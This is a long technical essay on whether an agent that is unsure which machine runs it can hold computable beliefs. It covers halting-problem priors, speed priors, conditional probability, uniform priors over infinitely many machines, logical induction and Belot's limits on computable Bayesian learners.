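The following example and the repair described after it are illustrations, not published results. An engineer has infinitely many machines, numbered from 1, and a numbered list of all possible programs. He picks one machine at random, choosing machine *i* with probability 2^(−*i*), and installs the agent on it. Machine *i* must finish running program *i* from the list before it can start the agent, so if program *i* never halts, the agent never starts.

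The agent knows all this and finds itself running. Let *h*(*i*) be 1 if program *i* halts and 0 if it runs forever. Bayes's rule gives

P(machine *i* | running) = 2^(−*i*) · *h*(*i*) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(−*j*) · *h*(*j*), summed over all machines *j*.

Z is the prior probability that the agent ever starts, so it is at most 1. The posterior probability of machine *i* is therefore 0 if program *i* runs forever, and at least 2^(−*i*) if it halts.

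No program can compute these posteriors to any requested accuracy, because a program that could would also decide, for every *i*, whether program *i* halts, which Turing proved impossible. The posterior of machine *i* is either 0 or at least 2^(−*i*), depending on whether program *i* halts, and an estimate accurate to within 2^(−(*i*+2)) is enough to distinguish the two cases. For machine 3, the posterior is either 0 or at least 1/8, so an estimate accurate to within 1/32 would be at most 1/32 in the first case and at least 3/32 in the second.

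The gap can affect what the agent should do. Suppose the agent is playing the Heating Up game and only machine 3 has a fan. The probability *p* that its machine stays cool is either 0 or at least 0.125. The game's threshold of 0.1 lies between these values, so the right action depends on whether program 3 halts. Somebody might work that out for a particular program, but the engineer can put any program third on his list, and no procedure gives the right answer for all of them.

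The posterior is still limit computable. A program can run the whole list in parallel and, at each stage, divide the probability among the machines whose programs have halted so far. Its estimate for a machine jumps up from 0 when that machine's program halts, then falls as other programs halt. But the posterior is not lower semicomputable. The posteriors of all the machines add up to 1, so if a program could approach each of them from below, it could run until its lower bounds added up to 0.999, and every bound would then be within 0.001 of the true value. That would make the posterior computable, which it is not. Leike and Hutter placed the predictions of Solomonoff induction at the same level, so on this scale the agent's beliefs about its location are exactly as hard to compute as those predictions.

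### Adding the starting step

Machines that start the agent very late cause the problem. Program 3 might still halt however long the agent has watched it run, and the prior gives machine 3 the same weight whether it starts the agent at step 10 or at step 10 billion. One fix is to include the starting step in the location. Each hypothesis is then a pair (*i*, *t*), meaning that machine *i* starts the agent at step *t*, and has prior probability 2^(−(*i*+*t*)). These probabilities add up to 1 over all machines and steps, counting both from 1.

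The finite test can check any pair. If a pair fails, its posterior is 0. If it passes, its posterior is

P(*i*, *t* | running) = 2^(−(*i*+*t*)) / W,

where W is the total prior weight of all the pairs that pass. The only infinite task is to compute W, and a program can do this to any accuracy. It checks every pair in which both numbers are at most *n*. The pairs with *i* above *n* have a total weight of 2^(−*n*), as do the pairs with *t* above *n*, so the unchecked pairs can add no more than 2 · 2^(−*n*) to W. For *n* = 20, the program makes 400 checks and knows W to within about two millionths.

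Because W is a denominator, the program also needs a positive lower bound on it. To find one, the program searches for a pair that passes. Such a pair must exist because the agent is running, and its weight is a lower bound on W. The program can then raise *n* until the unchecked weight is below any chosen fraction of that bound, so the posterior is computable.

This does not solve the halting problem, because there is no longer a gap between machine 3's posterior if program 3 halts and its posterior if program 3 runs forever. If program 3 halts only after a million steps, machine 3 may have a posterior of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), which an estimate of ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish from 0. The agent still can't find out whether machine 3 will ever start it, only that a late start would hardly affect its probabilities.

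Including the starting step in the weights biases the agent toward early starts. Suppose there are only three machines: machine 1 starts the agent at step 2, machine 2 starts it at step 10, and machine 3 never starts it. Under the original prior, machines 1 and 2 have weights 1/2 and 1/4, so machine 1 has posterior probability 2/3. With the starting step included, the weights are 2^(−3) and 2^(−12), and machine 1's posterior probability rises to 512/513. If only machine 2 has a fan, *p* falls from 1/3 to about 0.002, and the agent should switch from trying for all ten prizes to taking one, even though nothing it has observed about the two machines justifies the switch.

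The size of the bias also depends on the unit of time. If the agent counts time in blocks of ten steps, both machines start it in the first block, and machine 1's probability returns to 2/3. If machine 2 instead does the same work at half the speed and starts the agent at step 20, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Any prior over all the pairs must have some bias of this kind, because probabilities over infinitely many steps can add up to 1 only if they shrink toward 0. Computability alone does not determine how fast they should shrink.

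### The speed prior

Schmidhuber's speed prior also achieves computability by penalizing slow computation, but it assigns probabilities to strings of data, not to locations. In *The New AI*, he bases it on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. He postulates that all the things no method can compute within time *t* have a total prior probability at most inversely proportional to *t*.

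The weights come from an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, each program of at most *i* bits gets 2^(*i* − length) steps, so a 3-bit program gets 4 steps in phase 5 and 8 in phase 6. A program's weight increases by 2^(−*i*) · 2^(−length) for each phase *i* in which it prints the data. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, this gives a program that prints the data in *t* steps a weight of 2^(−2 · length)/*t*. The paper also proposes a variant with weight 2^(−length)/*t*, which is Solomonoff's weight divided by the running time.

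Both versions divide by *t*, a much weaker discount than 2^(−*t*). The same discount works for the engineer's machines. Each machine starts the agent at most once, so the machines that start it after step T have a combined weight of at most 1/T. A program can therefore again bound the weight it has not yet checked. Any discount that falls to 0 at a known rate also works. The table applies four weightings to the example in which machine 1 starts the agent at step 2 and machine 2, the only one with a fan, starts it at step 10.

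| Weight of machine *i* starting at step *t* | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Posterior of machine 1 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−*i*), no discount | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 2^(−*i*)/*t* | 1/4 | 1/40 | 10/11 | 0.091 |
| 2^(−2*i*)/*t* | 1/8 | 1/160 | 20/21 | 0.048 |
| 2^(−(*i*+*t*)) | 1/8 | 1/4,096 | 512/513 | 0.002 |

Even the gentlest of the three discounts pushes *p* below 0.1 and changes what the agent should do. Computing with a gentler discount also takes longer. To find the total weight to within 0.001, a program must check 11 steps on each of 11 machines with 2^(−(*i*+*t*)), but about 2,000 steps on each with 2^(−*i*)/*t*.

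Filan and colleagues use similar bounds to prove that their priors are computable. After *k* phases of FAST, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−*k*) to Schmidhuber's prior. For the variant, the bound is 2^(−*k*) + 1/(*k*+1), where the second term comes from programs longer than *k* bits, each of which needs more than *k* steps to read its own code. Bringing the uncounted weight below 0.01 takes 7 phases and about 1,500 steps under the first bound, but 100 phases and more than 10^32 steps under the second. In general, their algorithms take time exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for the variant. They also prove that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time.

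A predictor based on either Schmidhuber's speed prior or its variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. For the variant, Filan and colleagues also bound the extra errors on random data whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, but the corresponding question about Schmidhuber's prior remained open. They point out that Solomonoff's prior and the speed priors each predict every sequence in some complexity class, so each must be harder to compute than anything in that class.

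Schmidhuber defends the time penalty in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* with an argument about self-location. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who uses FAST to simulate all universes. An observer in one of them can infer that the programmer had enough resources to compute at least one copy of that observer, but does not know which phase FAST has reached. Later phases require far more computation, so Schmidhuber thinks the observer should treat them as less likely. He accepts that the probability of the observer's universe continuing into the next phase is then at most 50 percent, that an infinite future has probability 0, and that apparently random events such as neutron decay must follow some short, fast algorithm.

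This argument gives an observer a reason to apply the penalty if the observer believes that someone with limited resources is simulating the world. It doesn't help much in the engineer example, because he has already built both machines and is running them side by side, and eight extra steps use almost no extra resources. An agent that knew this would have little reason to think itself ten times as likely to be on machine 1.

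### Exact measurements and noisy ones

So far the agent's only evidence has been that it is running. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) shows that learning from a measurement can be impossible to compute even when the prior and the measuring process are both computable. The paper's construction uses two random quantities, N and X. We can take N to be the number of the machine running the agent and X to be a reading from its sensor.

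N is a random non-negative integer that equals *n* with probability (4/5) · 5^(−*n*). X is a random number between 0 and 1, generated one binary digit at a time. If program N never halts, every digit is a fair coin flip. If it halts at step *k*, digit *k* is instead 0 with probability 2/3, and the other digits are still fair coin flips. A computer can generate X because running program N for *k* steps shows whether digit *k* should be biased. The joint distribution of N and X is therefore computable.

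Suppose the agent learns the exact value *x* of the reading, with all its infinitely many digits. Bayes's rule gives

P(N = *n* | X = *x*) = *d*ₙ(*x*) · P(N = *n*) / D(*x*), where D(*x*) = Σ *d*ₘ(*x*) · P(N = *m*).

Here *d*ₙ(*x*) measures how well the reading fits machine *n*. It is 1 if program *n* never halts. If the program does halt, *d*ₙ(*x*) is 4/3 when the digit of *x* for that step is 0 and 2/3 when it is 1. Multiplying the denominator by 15/4 gives

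(15/4) · D(*x*) = Σ 3*d*ₘ(*x*) · 5^(−*m*),

which is a number written in base 5. Its digit for program *m* is 3 if the program runs forever, and 2 or 4 if it halts. Someone who could compute the conditional probability for a single machine could work out the denominator from it and then read off which programs halt. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute the conditional probabilities on any set of readings whose total probability exceeds 5/6. They also build a version in which the probabilities change smoothly with the reading, and these are not computable either.

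A real sensor delivers only finitely many digits. After *m* digits, a program can run each candidate program for *m* steps and compute the posterior to any accuracy, because a candidate that halts later has not yet affected the digits. As more digits arrive, these posteriors converge to the exact one, but no program can compute how close they are. The theorem is a serious problem for an ideal agent that conditions on exact real numbers, but it does not apply to an agent that conditions only on the digits it has received.

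Certain kinds of noise also make the posterior computable. Ackerman and colleagues prove this for an agent that sees X plus an independent random error whose probability density is bounded and computable, as the bell curve's is. The noise hides the distant digits of X, so a program that halts very late makes little difference to what the agent should believe. They add that the noisy posterior approaches the exact one as the noise shrinks, but no program can calculate how little noise would keep the difference below a given bound, such as 0.01. If one could, the exact posterior would be computable.

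The halting example fails for a different reason. The agent's evidence there has positive probability, whereas each exact reading in the construction by Ackerman and colleagues has probability 0. Conditioning on an event of positive probability is computable if the prior is computable and a program can decide, outside a set of cases with total probability 0, whether the event occurs. But no program can decide whether the engineer's chosen machine ever starts the agent. Adding the starting step helps because the finite test can decide whether machine *i* starts the agent at step *t*.

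The posteriors in the halting example would still be uncomputable if the agent's evidence were noisy. Suppose its only evidence about whether the chosen machine ever starts it is an indicator light that is right nine times in ten. When the light indicates yes, machine *i* gets a weight of 0.9 · 2^(−*i*) if program *i* halts and 0.1 · 2^(−*i*) if it does not. The two possible weights now differ by a factor of nine, where before one was zero and the other positive. A program that could compute the posteriors and had been told whether program 1 halts could compare every other machine with machine 1 and again decide which programs halt.

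### Even division among infinitely many machines

The prior 2^(−*i*) favours machine 1 merely because of its number. An agent can avoid this with two machines by giving each a probability of one half, but it cannot give infinitely many machines equal probabilities if those probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity is the standard axiom that, for an infinite numbered list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. If every machine had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would have a total probability of 2, which is more than the maximum of 1. If every machine had probability 0, the total would be 0, although the agent is certain that it is on one of them.

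The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the axiom because he thought a person could reasonably know nothing about a whole number except that it is not negative, and treat all its possible values alike. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, notes a Dutch Book argument for the axiom, which is an argument that anyone who breaks it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent that gives each machine probability 0 should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay a pound if machine 1 is running it, and to make the same promise for every other machine. If it makes all these promises, it is certain to lose a pound. Someone who agrees with de Finetti can reply that nobody has to settle infinitely many bets.

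*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) describes a stranger consequence of even division. The paper criticizes Elga's principle that a person should give equal probability to any two positions in the same world that are indistinguishable from the inside. In its story, Dr Evil has made infinitely many immortal copies of a woman named Morgan and written a serial number on each copy's left leg. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. Morgan can see neither number. How likely is it that her left number is at least as large as her right one?

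Suppose the left number is 57. Only 58 values of the right number are small enough, and infinitely many are too large, so the probability is 0. The same reasoning applies to any left number. Now suppose the right number is 68. Only 68 values of the left number are too small, and infinitely many are large enough, so the probability is 1. This reasoning likewise applies to any right number. Morgan therefore seems entitled to conclude both that the probability is 0 and that it is 1.

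She can escape contradiction by refusing to draw either conclusion. But then she must give up the principle that if a claim has the same probability whichever of several possibilities is true, it simply has that probability. Weatherson finds this principle more plausible than Elga's. His puzzle also applies to an agent that is unsure of both its machine and its starting step. An agent with the prior 2^(−(*i*+*t*)) avoids the paradox, but only because that prior favours small numbers. It gives a probability of 2/3 that the machine's number is at least as large as the step.

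An agent could also keep the rule of addition for finitely many possibilities and drop it for infinitely many. Each machine then has probability 0, but sets of machines can have positive probabilities. For example, the odd-numbered machines can have probability 1/2 because the share of odd numbers among the first *n* machines approaches 1/2 as *n* grows. This limit is called the set's natural density. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) points out that some sets have no natural density, and that the usual definitions of a uniform measure do not determine the probabilities of these sets.

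This matters if the engineer puts fans only on the machines whose numbers begin with a 9. Among the first 8,999 machines, 111 have fans, or about 1.2 percent. Among the first 9,999, 1,111 do, or about 11.1 percent. The share swings between roughly these values forever. Some finitely additive measures that respect natural density assign the machines with fans a probability of 1/81 and others assign them 1/9, so the assumption that all machines are alike does not determine whether *p* exceeds 0.1. A program can correctly print 0 as the probability of each machine, but the agent cannot decide what to do from those zeros.

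*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) gives each ticket in a fair infinite lottery an infinitesimal probability, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The probability of a set is the "number" of its members divided by the infinite "number" of all tickets. This restores a form of additivity, and no ticket has probability 0. However, a program that approximates probabilities by ordinary fractions would still output 0 as the probability of every machine. Infinitesimals may improve the account of fairness, but they do not give the agent the kind of computable distribution it needs.

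### No computable prior on the integers dominates the rest

An agent that has to favour some machines might look for a computable distribution that dominates every other computable one, meaning that it gives each machine at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other distribution gives it.

No such distribution exists, even on the whole numbers. For any computable distribution *p*, the probabilities add up to 1, so they must get arbitrarily small. A program can therefore search for a number *n*₁ with *p*(*n*₁) below 1/4, then a larger number *n*₂ with *p*(*n*₂) below 1/16, and so on, with *p*(*n*ₖ) below 4^(−*k*) at stage *k*. Let *q* be the distribution that gives each *n*ₖ probability 2^(−*k*) and every other number 0. A program can compute *q*(*n*) by continuing the search until it passes *n*. Dominance requires *p* to stay above some fixed fraction of *q*, but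 *q*(*n*ₖ) is more than 2^*k* times *p*(*n*ₖ), so no fraction works for every *k*.

For example, if *p*(*n*) is 2^(−*n*), the search finds 3, 5, 7 and so on. At machine 21, *p* is about one in two million and *q* is 1/1,024, which is 2,048 times as large.

Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves the general result, both for separate objects such as these and for distributions over infinite sequences. He also shows that a limit computable prior can dominate all lower semicomputable priors, as Solomonoff's does, but no limit computable prior can dominate all limit computable priors.

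The practical harm from failing to dominate varies. If the engineer chooses the machine according to *q* in the example above, an agent that uses *p* has a logarithmic score only 3 bits worse on average than one that uses *q*. An engineer who wanted to do more harm could make the average loss infinite by choosing each *n*ₖ so that *p*(*n*ₖ) was below 2^(−(*k*+2^*k*)). He would need to know the agent's prior, but could then do this with an ordinary program.

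### A model that contains the machine running it

All these calculations assume that the agent can represent a world that includes the machine it runs on. Wentworth argues in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* that this is easier than it looks. A program can store an infinite list of even numbers as a short rule and calculate each entry only when it is needed, a technique called lazy evaluation. In the same way, a small machine can store a model of a large world, even one that contains the machine and its copy of the model.

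Wentworth's example is a machine with a tape, a head that reads and writes on it, and channels for inputs, outputs and random bits. The state of each part depends only on the states of a few parts one step earlier, so a finite set of equations gives the probabilities for the machine's whole future. The designer can write these equations on the machine's starting tape. The description has to include the tape it is written on, which the designer can achieve by quining, the technique for writing programs that print their own source code. The machine can then answer questions about itself by ordinary probabilistic calculation.

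Some of these questions have no answer. Suppose the machine outputs 00 at every step until it finishes its calculation, then outputs 10 for "zero" or 11 for "one". The designer programs it to work out which of these two final outputs is less likely to come first, and to give that one. The calculation may never finish, in which case the machine outputs 00 forever and there is no first final output. Wentworth stresses that even an outside observer with unlimited computing power could not answer the question, because it refers to something that does not exist. He adds that a different kind of reasoning program could use its random bits to output "zero" or "one" with probability one half each. Neither output would then be less likely, and the machine's prediction about itself would be correct.

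Questions about a particular variable, such as the output at step 500, don't lead to this trouble. The machine can calculate the answer, although this may take longer than the machine has before it must act. The same is true of a question about location such as whether machine 3 starts the agent at step 500. Whether machine 3 ever starts the agent also has a definite answer, unlike the question about the first final output, but a step-by-step search for a start will run forever if there is none.

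Wentworth therefore thinks the main problem is finding ways to answer more questions without such failures, and that writing the model down is a lesser one. An agent may not need to answer them all. He thinks it will certainly need something like Bayesian updating, though it could store its data and consult them only when they are relevant to a question. Which other questions it must be able to answer depends on how it makes decisions, and he leaves that open.

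## The case for requiring computable beliefs

The case for requiring computable beliefs begins with the purpose of a probability, which is to guide action. Only a number that the agent can produce can do that. In the Heating Up game, the agent chooses by comparing 0.1 with a number that its own program has computed. If a theory of rational belief assigns the agent a probability *p* that no program can calculate, *p* has no influence on the choice. Even if someone revised the theory to assign a different *p*, the same code with the same inputs would still print the same action.

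The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar demand of inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language in order to measure how strongly evidence supports them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) takes two conditions from his papers: the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be in some sense accessible. Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine, "a computing machine that can extrapolate certain kinds of empirical regularities", so its rule has to be one that a machine can carry out.

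Mercier and colleagues think that a finite agent cannot make do with guesses that converge to *p*. They compare such guesses with the large-sample methods of statistics, which also reach the truth only in the limit. Sensible scientists rely on those methods when they know that the error shrinks reasonably fast. With a probability that is merely limit computable, nobody knows how far the current guess is from the true value, or even whether it is too high or too low.

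### The computable Bayesian programme

Some philosophers have built a theory of belief on this demand. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, keeps the usual Bayesian framework but assumes that an agent's thinking is limited to what a Turing machine can compute, with no limit on time or memory. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that computable probability theory is a fitting way to model more realistic reasoners. The restriction excludes little in practice, since most distributions that statisticians use are computable.

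One attraction of the programme is that it sharpens classical theorems about learning. Suppose the cellar and attic machines each have a sensor that reports "warm" or "cool" every minute. The attic sensor reports "warm" 60 percent of the time and the cellar sensor 40 percent. An agent that starts out undecided multiplies its odds on the attic by 1.5 after each warm report and divides them by 1.5 after each cool one. After 60 warm and 40 cool reports, the odds are 1.5^20, or about 3,325 to 1. Paul Lévy's Upward Theorem generalizes this. If the data would settle a question in the limit, the agent's own prior assigns probability one to its estimates converging to the true answer.

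"With probability one" allows for exceptions. If the reports alternated between warm and cool forever, the agent's probability for the attic would move between 0.5 and 0.6 and never settle. Lévy's theorem implies that such streams have total probability zero, but does not describe them. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, describe them for computable priors. They use tests that give every stream a score, which may be infinite. In one kind of test, a program can approximate each score from below, and the average score under the prior is a computable number. A stream is Schnorr random if no test of this kind gives it an infinite score. The alternating stream fails because one such test counts how many reports follow the alternating pattern before the first departure from it. For various classes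 of quantities, Huttegger and colleagues show that the estimates converge on exactly the streams that are random in this or a related sense. They also identify cases in which a program can compute how much data the agent needs for a given accuracy.

*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) gives a similar result about agreement. It characterizes the streams on which agents with different but close enough computable priors come to make nearly the same forecasts.

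These theorems help with location only when the data distinguish one location from another. Otherwise, two agents could agree on every forecast and still disagree forever about which machine is running them.

Lopez-Wild's main theorem has more direct consequences for location because it applies to the even division of probability among infinitely many machines that de Finetti wanted to allow. In that division, every finite set of machines has probability 0 and the set of all machines has probability 1. A program that calculates the probability of a set might receive the set as an endless series of answers about whether machine 1 belongs to it, whether machine 2 does, and so on. If every answer is yes, the program must at some point print an estimate close to 1. If it does so after a million answers, it could be wrong, because the set might contain only the first million machines and so have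 probability 0. Lopez-Wild argues that, for the same reason, no program can compute a probability function that is additive for finitely many alternatives but not for infinitely many. He concludes that if a bounded agent's beliefs are coherent, they must be countably additive.

The conclusion depends on how the program receives the set. If it gets a complete description, such as "every machine except 3 and 7", it can print 0 for each finite set and 1 for each set that leaves out only finitely many machines. These answers are computable and finitely additive but not countably additive. Computability therefore counts against de Finetti's even division only if the agent needs probabilities for sets it cannot describe completely.

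### Three requirements

Requiring beliefs to be computable can mean at least three things. The output requirement is that a program computes every number the agent uses. The distribution requirement is that all these numbers approximate one coherent, computable distribution, to any precision requested. The budget requirement adds that the agent must obtain these numbers before it has to act.

A program automatically meets the output requirement but may not meet the distribution requirement. In the engineer example, machine *i* must finish running program *i* before it can start the agent. No program can compute the agent's posterior over those machines, but a program can print a new guess every day by dividing the probability among the machines whose programs have halted so far. Suppose program 2 halts on day 1, program 3 on day 5 and program 1 on day 1,000. If only machine 3 has a fan, the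 agent's estimate of *p* is 0 on day 1, 1/3 on day 5 and 1/7 on day 1,000. The agent has computed each of these numbers, and each day's table is a coherent distribution, but no computable distribution underlies the whole series.

This weakens the opening argument. Only computed numbers can guide action, but the daily guesses are computed numbers and do guide the agent's action. Defenders of the distribution requirement therefore need a further premise. They can point out that the daily guesses come without an error bound, so the agent cannot tell whether to act now or wait. They can also object that the agent's beliefs change when it has learned nothing new about the world. A bookmaker with a faster computer could bet with the agent at today's odds, knowing how tomorrow's odds will differ.

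In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) analyses how an agent can search through small models to approximate a larger model that it cannot list explicitly. This search would meet the distribution requirement only if the larger model were computable and the agent could bound its own error.

Beliefs about location can sometimes meet the distribution requirement. For example, an agent that discounts late starts can compute its posterior over the engineer's machines. The budget requirement is harder to state for such an agent, because its budget may depend on its location. If the attic machine runs at a tenth of the speed of the cellar machine, and the agent does not know which one it is running on, it does not know how many steps it has left.

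### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the best-developed computable theory of belief about uncomputed facts, gives up the distribution requirement. It addresses logical uncertainty, such as doubt about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even when the reasoner has not had time to calculate it. Standard probability theory rules out such doubt because it requires a coherent agent to be at least as sure of a statement's implications as of the statement itself. If the digit is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the agent must be at least as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

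Logical induction treats beliefs as market prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

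This condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it prices "machine *n* starts the agent within a billion steps" at 30 cents for one machine after another, and four in five of these sentences turn out true. A trader that keeps buying gains 50 cents a share on average, so the prices must eventually rise. The reasoner can learn such a pattern long before it could check the sentences themselves. Similarly, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, it learns to assign about a 10 percent probability to a distant digit being 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm satisfies the condition.

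The condition does not guarantee coherence on any particular day. Suppose the reasoner will pay 70 cents for a share of "program 5 prints 0" and 70 cents for a share of "program 5 prints 1", although at most one can be true. A trader can sell it one share of each for $1.40 and pay out at most a dollar. If the reasoner kept making mistakes of this size, and a fast program could spot them, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The condition forbids that, but it allows a thousand such mistakes. The reasoner's beliefs become fully coherent only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about.

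No program can compute a logical inductor's limiting prices to arbitrary precision, because they dominate Solomonoff's M, and Leike and Hutter proved that no computable prior can do that. A logical inductor therefore meets the output requirement every day while approaching a distribution that fails the distribution requirement. It is a strong example for the view that a program can reason well without having a computable distribution.

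Logical induction lets an embedded agent assign a probability to whether machine 3 ever starts the agent while the computation is still running, because the answer follows from the description of the world. It doesn't help the agent work out whether this copy of the program is in the cellar or the attic, since the description doesn't determine that and more thinking cannot settle it.

### What an agent's environment can simulate

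A result about embedded agents might seem to strengthen the case. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider a world that can run any algorithm and in which each part changes according to the state of a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life is an example, because each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. They prove that if everything that affects the internal cells must come through the input cells, the agent's situation is equivalent to that of an ordinary learner in an environment it can only partly observe.

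The agent's capacity is finite, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. An agent with 20 internal cells, each black or white, has 2^20 possible states, or about a million. If its inputs never change, it must return to an earlier state within about a million steps and then repeat itself forever.

This establishes more than the output requirement, since a finite-state machine produces everything the agent prints. But it does not establish the distribution requirement and, taken literally, rules it out for many distributions. A finite-state machine cannot keep printing the digits of 1/√2 forever, because they never settle into a repeating pattern. Even the simple prior 2^(−*n*) includes fractions too long for the agent to store. Lopez-Wild can reply that he deliberately ignores limits on memory, and that a machine with more memory could print the next digit. But a computable distribution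 is also an idealization, and no embedded agent of this kind fully has one.

The rest of the paper is about interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent's maximum interactivity rises with its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops changing, its measured interactivity immediately falls to zero, because the measure compares a predictor that learns with one that does not. These results depend on the agent having interactivity as its goal.

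The definition of interactivity uses the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which no program can compute in general, so the agent works with an approximation based on its own prediction errors. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore judge the agent by an incomputable quantity, while the agent acts on numbers it can compute. This also bears on the opening argument, because someone who rejects the distribution requirement could treat probabilities in the same way.

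### A machine that does the opposite

Putnam raised a difficulty for computable learning that is easy to reproduce in the two-machine case. The cellar machine runs the agent, which watches a lamp and predicts at each step whether the lamp will be on or off. The attic machine runs another copy of the agent's program with the same inputs and estimates, to within 0.1, the probability that the agent's prior assigns to the lamp being on. It turns the lamp on if the estimate is below 0.5 and off otherwise.

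Leike and Hutter used the same idea to prove that no program computes M. The agent's prior gives each thing the lamp does a probability of at most 0.6. The agent therefore never becomes confident about what the lamp will do next, even though the lamp follows a simple computable rule. This doesn't contradict Lévy's theorem, because the prior gives the lamp's whole sequence probability zero.

Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows exactly which classes of bit streams generated by programs a computable prior can confidently learn. A prior confidently learns a stream if its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 as the stream continues. A computable prior can confidently learn every stream in a class if and only if there is a list S₁, S₂, S₃, … that contains the whole class and a single program that can print any bit of any stream in the list.

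A list is enough. Belot first pads it so that every finite string of bits begins some stream on it. The agent can then give the first stream, S₁, probability 9/10, the second, S₂, 9/100, the third 9/1,000 and so on. Suppose the true stream is S₂. Once the data contradict S₁, S₂ has a weight of 0.09 and all the later streams together have 0.01, so the agent gives S₂'s next bit a probability of at least 0.9. This probability approaches 1 as the data eliminate more of the later streams.

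A list is necessary because every computable prior determines one that contains all the streams it confidently learns. The prior can be turned into a predictor that always outputs a next bit, choosing the one that a rough estimate favours. One program can then generate a list of streams by starting from each finite string of bits and repeatedly adding the bit the predictor outputs. If the prior confidently learns a stream, the predictor gets every bit right from some point on, so the stream is the continuation of its own opening and appears on the list. But no such list contains every computable stream, because a program can construct a missing one by reversing the first bit of S₁, the second bit of S₂ and so on.

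No computable method eventually predicts every bit correctly on all computable streams, so the lamp is a problem for every computable method, not just Bayesian ones. But computable Bayesians have an extra limitation. Belot considers streams that describe themselves. Each begins with some number *k* of 0s and then a 1, and program number *k* generates the whole stream. A simple learner counts the 0s and then runs program *k* to get each later bit. It makes only one mistake, on the first 1. Yet no computable prior confidently learns all these streams. A computable prior must give a probability for the next bit after any string, even if the program that the string points to will never print one, whereas the simple learner can run that program forever without making a prediction.

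A computable prior can copy this learner's predictions, but only with probabilities that stay close to 1/2. Belot's construction starts with a probability of 1/2 for each bit and shifts it slightly towards the learner's prediction, if there is one. The shift is smaller the longer the prediction takes to compute. If the learner predicts a 0 after six stages of computation, the prior gives 0 a probability of 0.5000001. An agent with this prior may eventually favour the right bit every time and still refuse a bet that pays even slightly worse than even money. Belot proves that a prior that learns this much must be nearly indifferent in this way. He also proves that a computable prior which comes to favour the right bits on every self-describing stream cannot give probability 1 to the claim that its data are computable, even if the agent knows that they are.

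Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein had already found a related limitation of computable Bayesian learners in their 1988 paper, *Mechanical Learners Pay a Price for Bayesianism*. Belot cites it alongside work by Juhl on learners that must eventually settle on the number of a program generating the data. A computable Bayesian given that task in effect works down a list of hypotheses, always choosing the most probable one that fits. Some learning tasks are easy for other computable learners but impossible for any computable learner that works down a list.

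Defenders of the distribution requirement can accept all this and ask what the alternatives are. Solomonoff's universal prior avoids the lamp problem only because no program computes it, and an agent that randomizes may avoid it in another way. A learner that sometimes waits forever is also of little use to an agent with a deadline. But these results show that the distribution requirement has a drawback that the output requirement lacks, because it forces the agent to have an answer ready in situations where a better learner would have none.

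### When "some step runs me" is a sentence

The prior in Belot's theorem covers only streams of bits. Putnam's first condition requires much more, since a language that can express scientific hypotheses must at least contain arithmetic. An agent with such a language can write the sentence "there is a step at which machine 3 runs me", because arithmetic can use numbers to describe programs and their steps. Mercier and colleagues ask whether a computable distribution can cover every sentence of this language.

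They first examine a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which includes a natural rule for "there is": the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. The rule can be applied to the sentence "some step of machine 3 runs the agent", assuming that the agent gives probability 1 to everything provable in arithmetic. If some step does run the agent, a finite calculation proves it, so the sentence gets probability 1. If no step does, then for every *n* a finite calculation proves that none of the first *n* steps does, so the limit is 0. A program that could compute this probability to within 1/4 for any machine could therefore tell whether that machine ever runs the agent, which would solve the halting problem.

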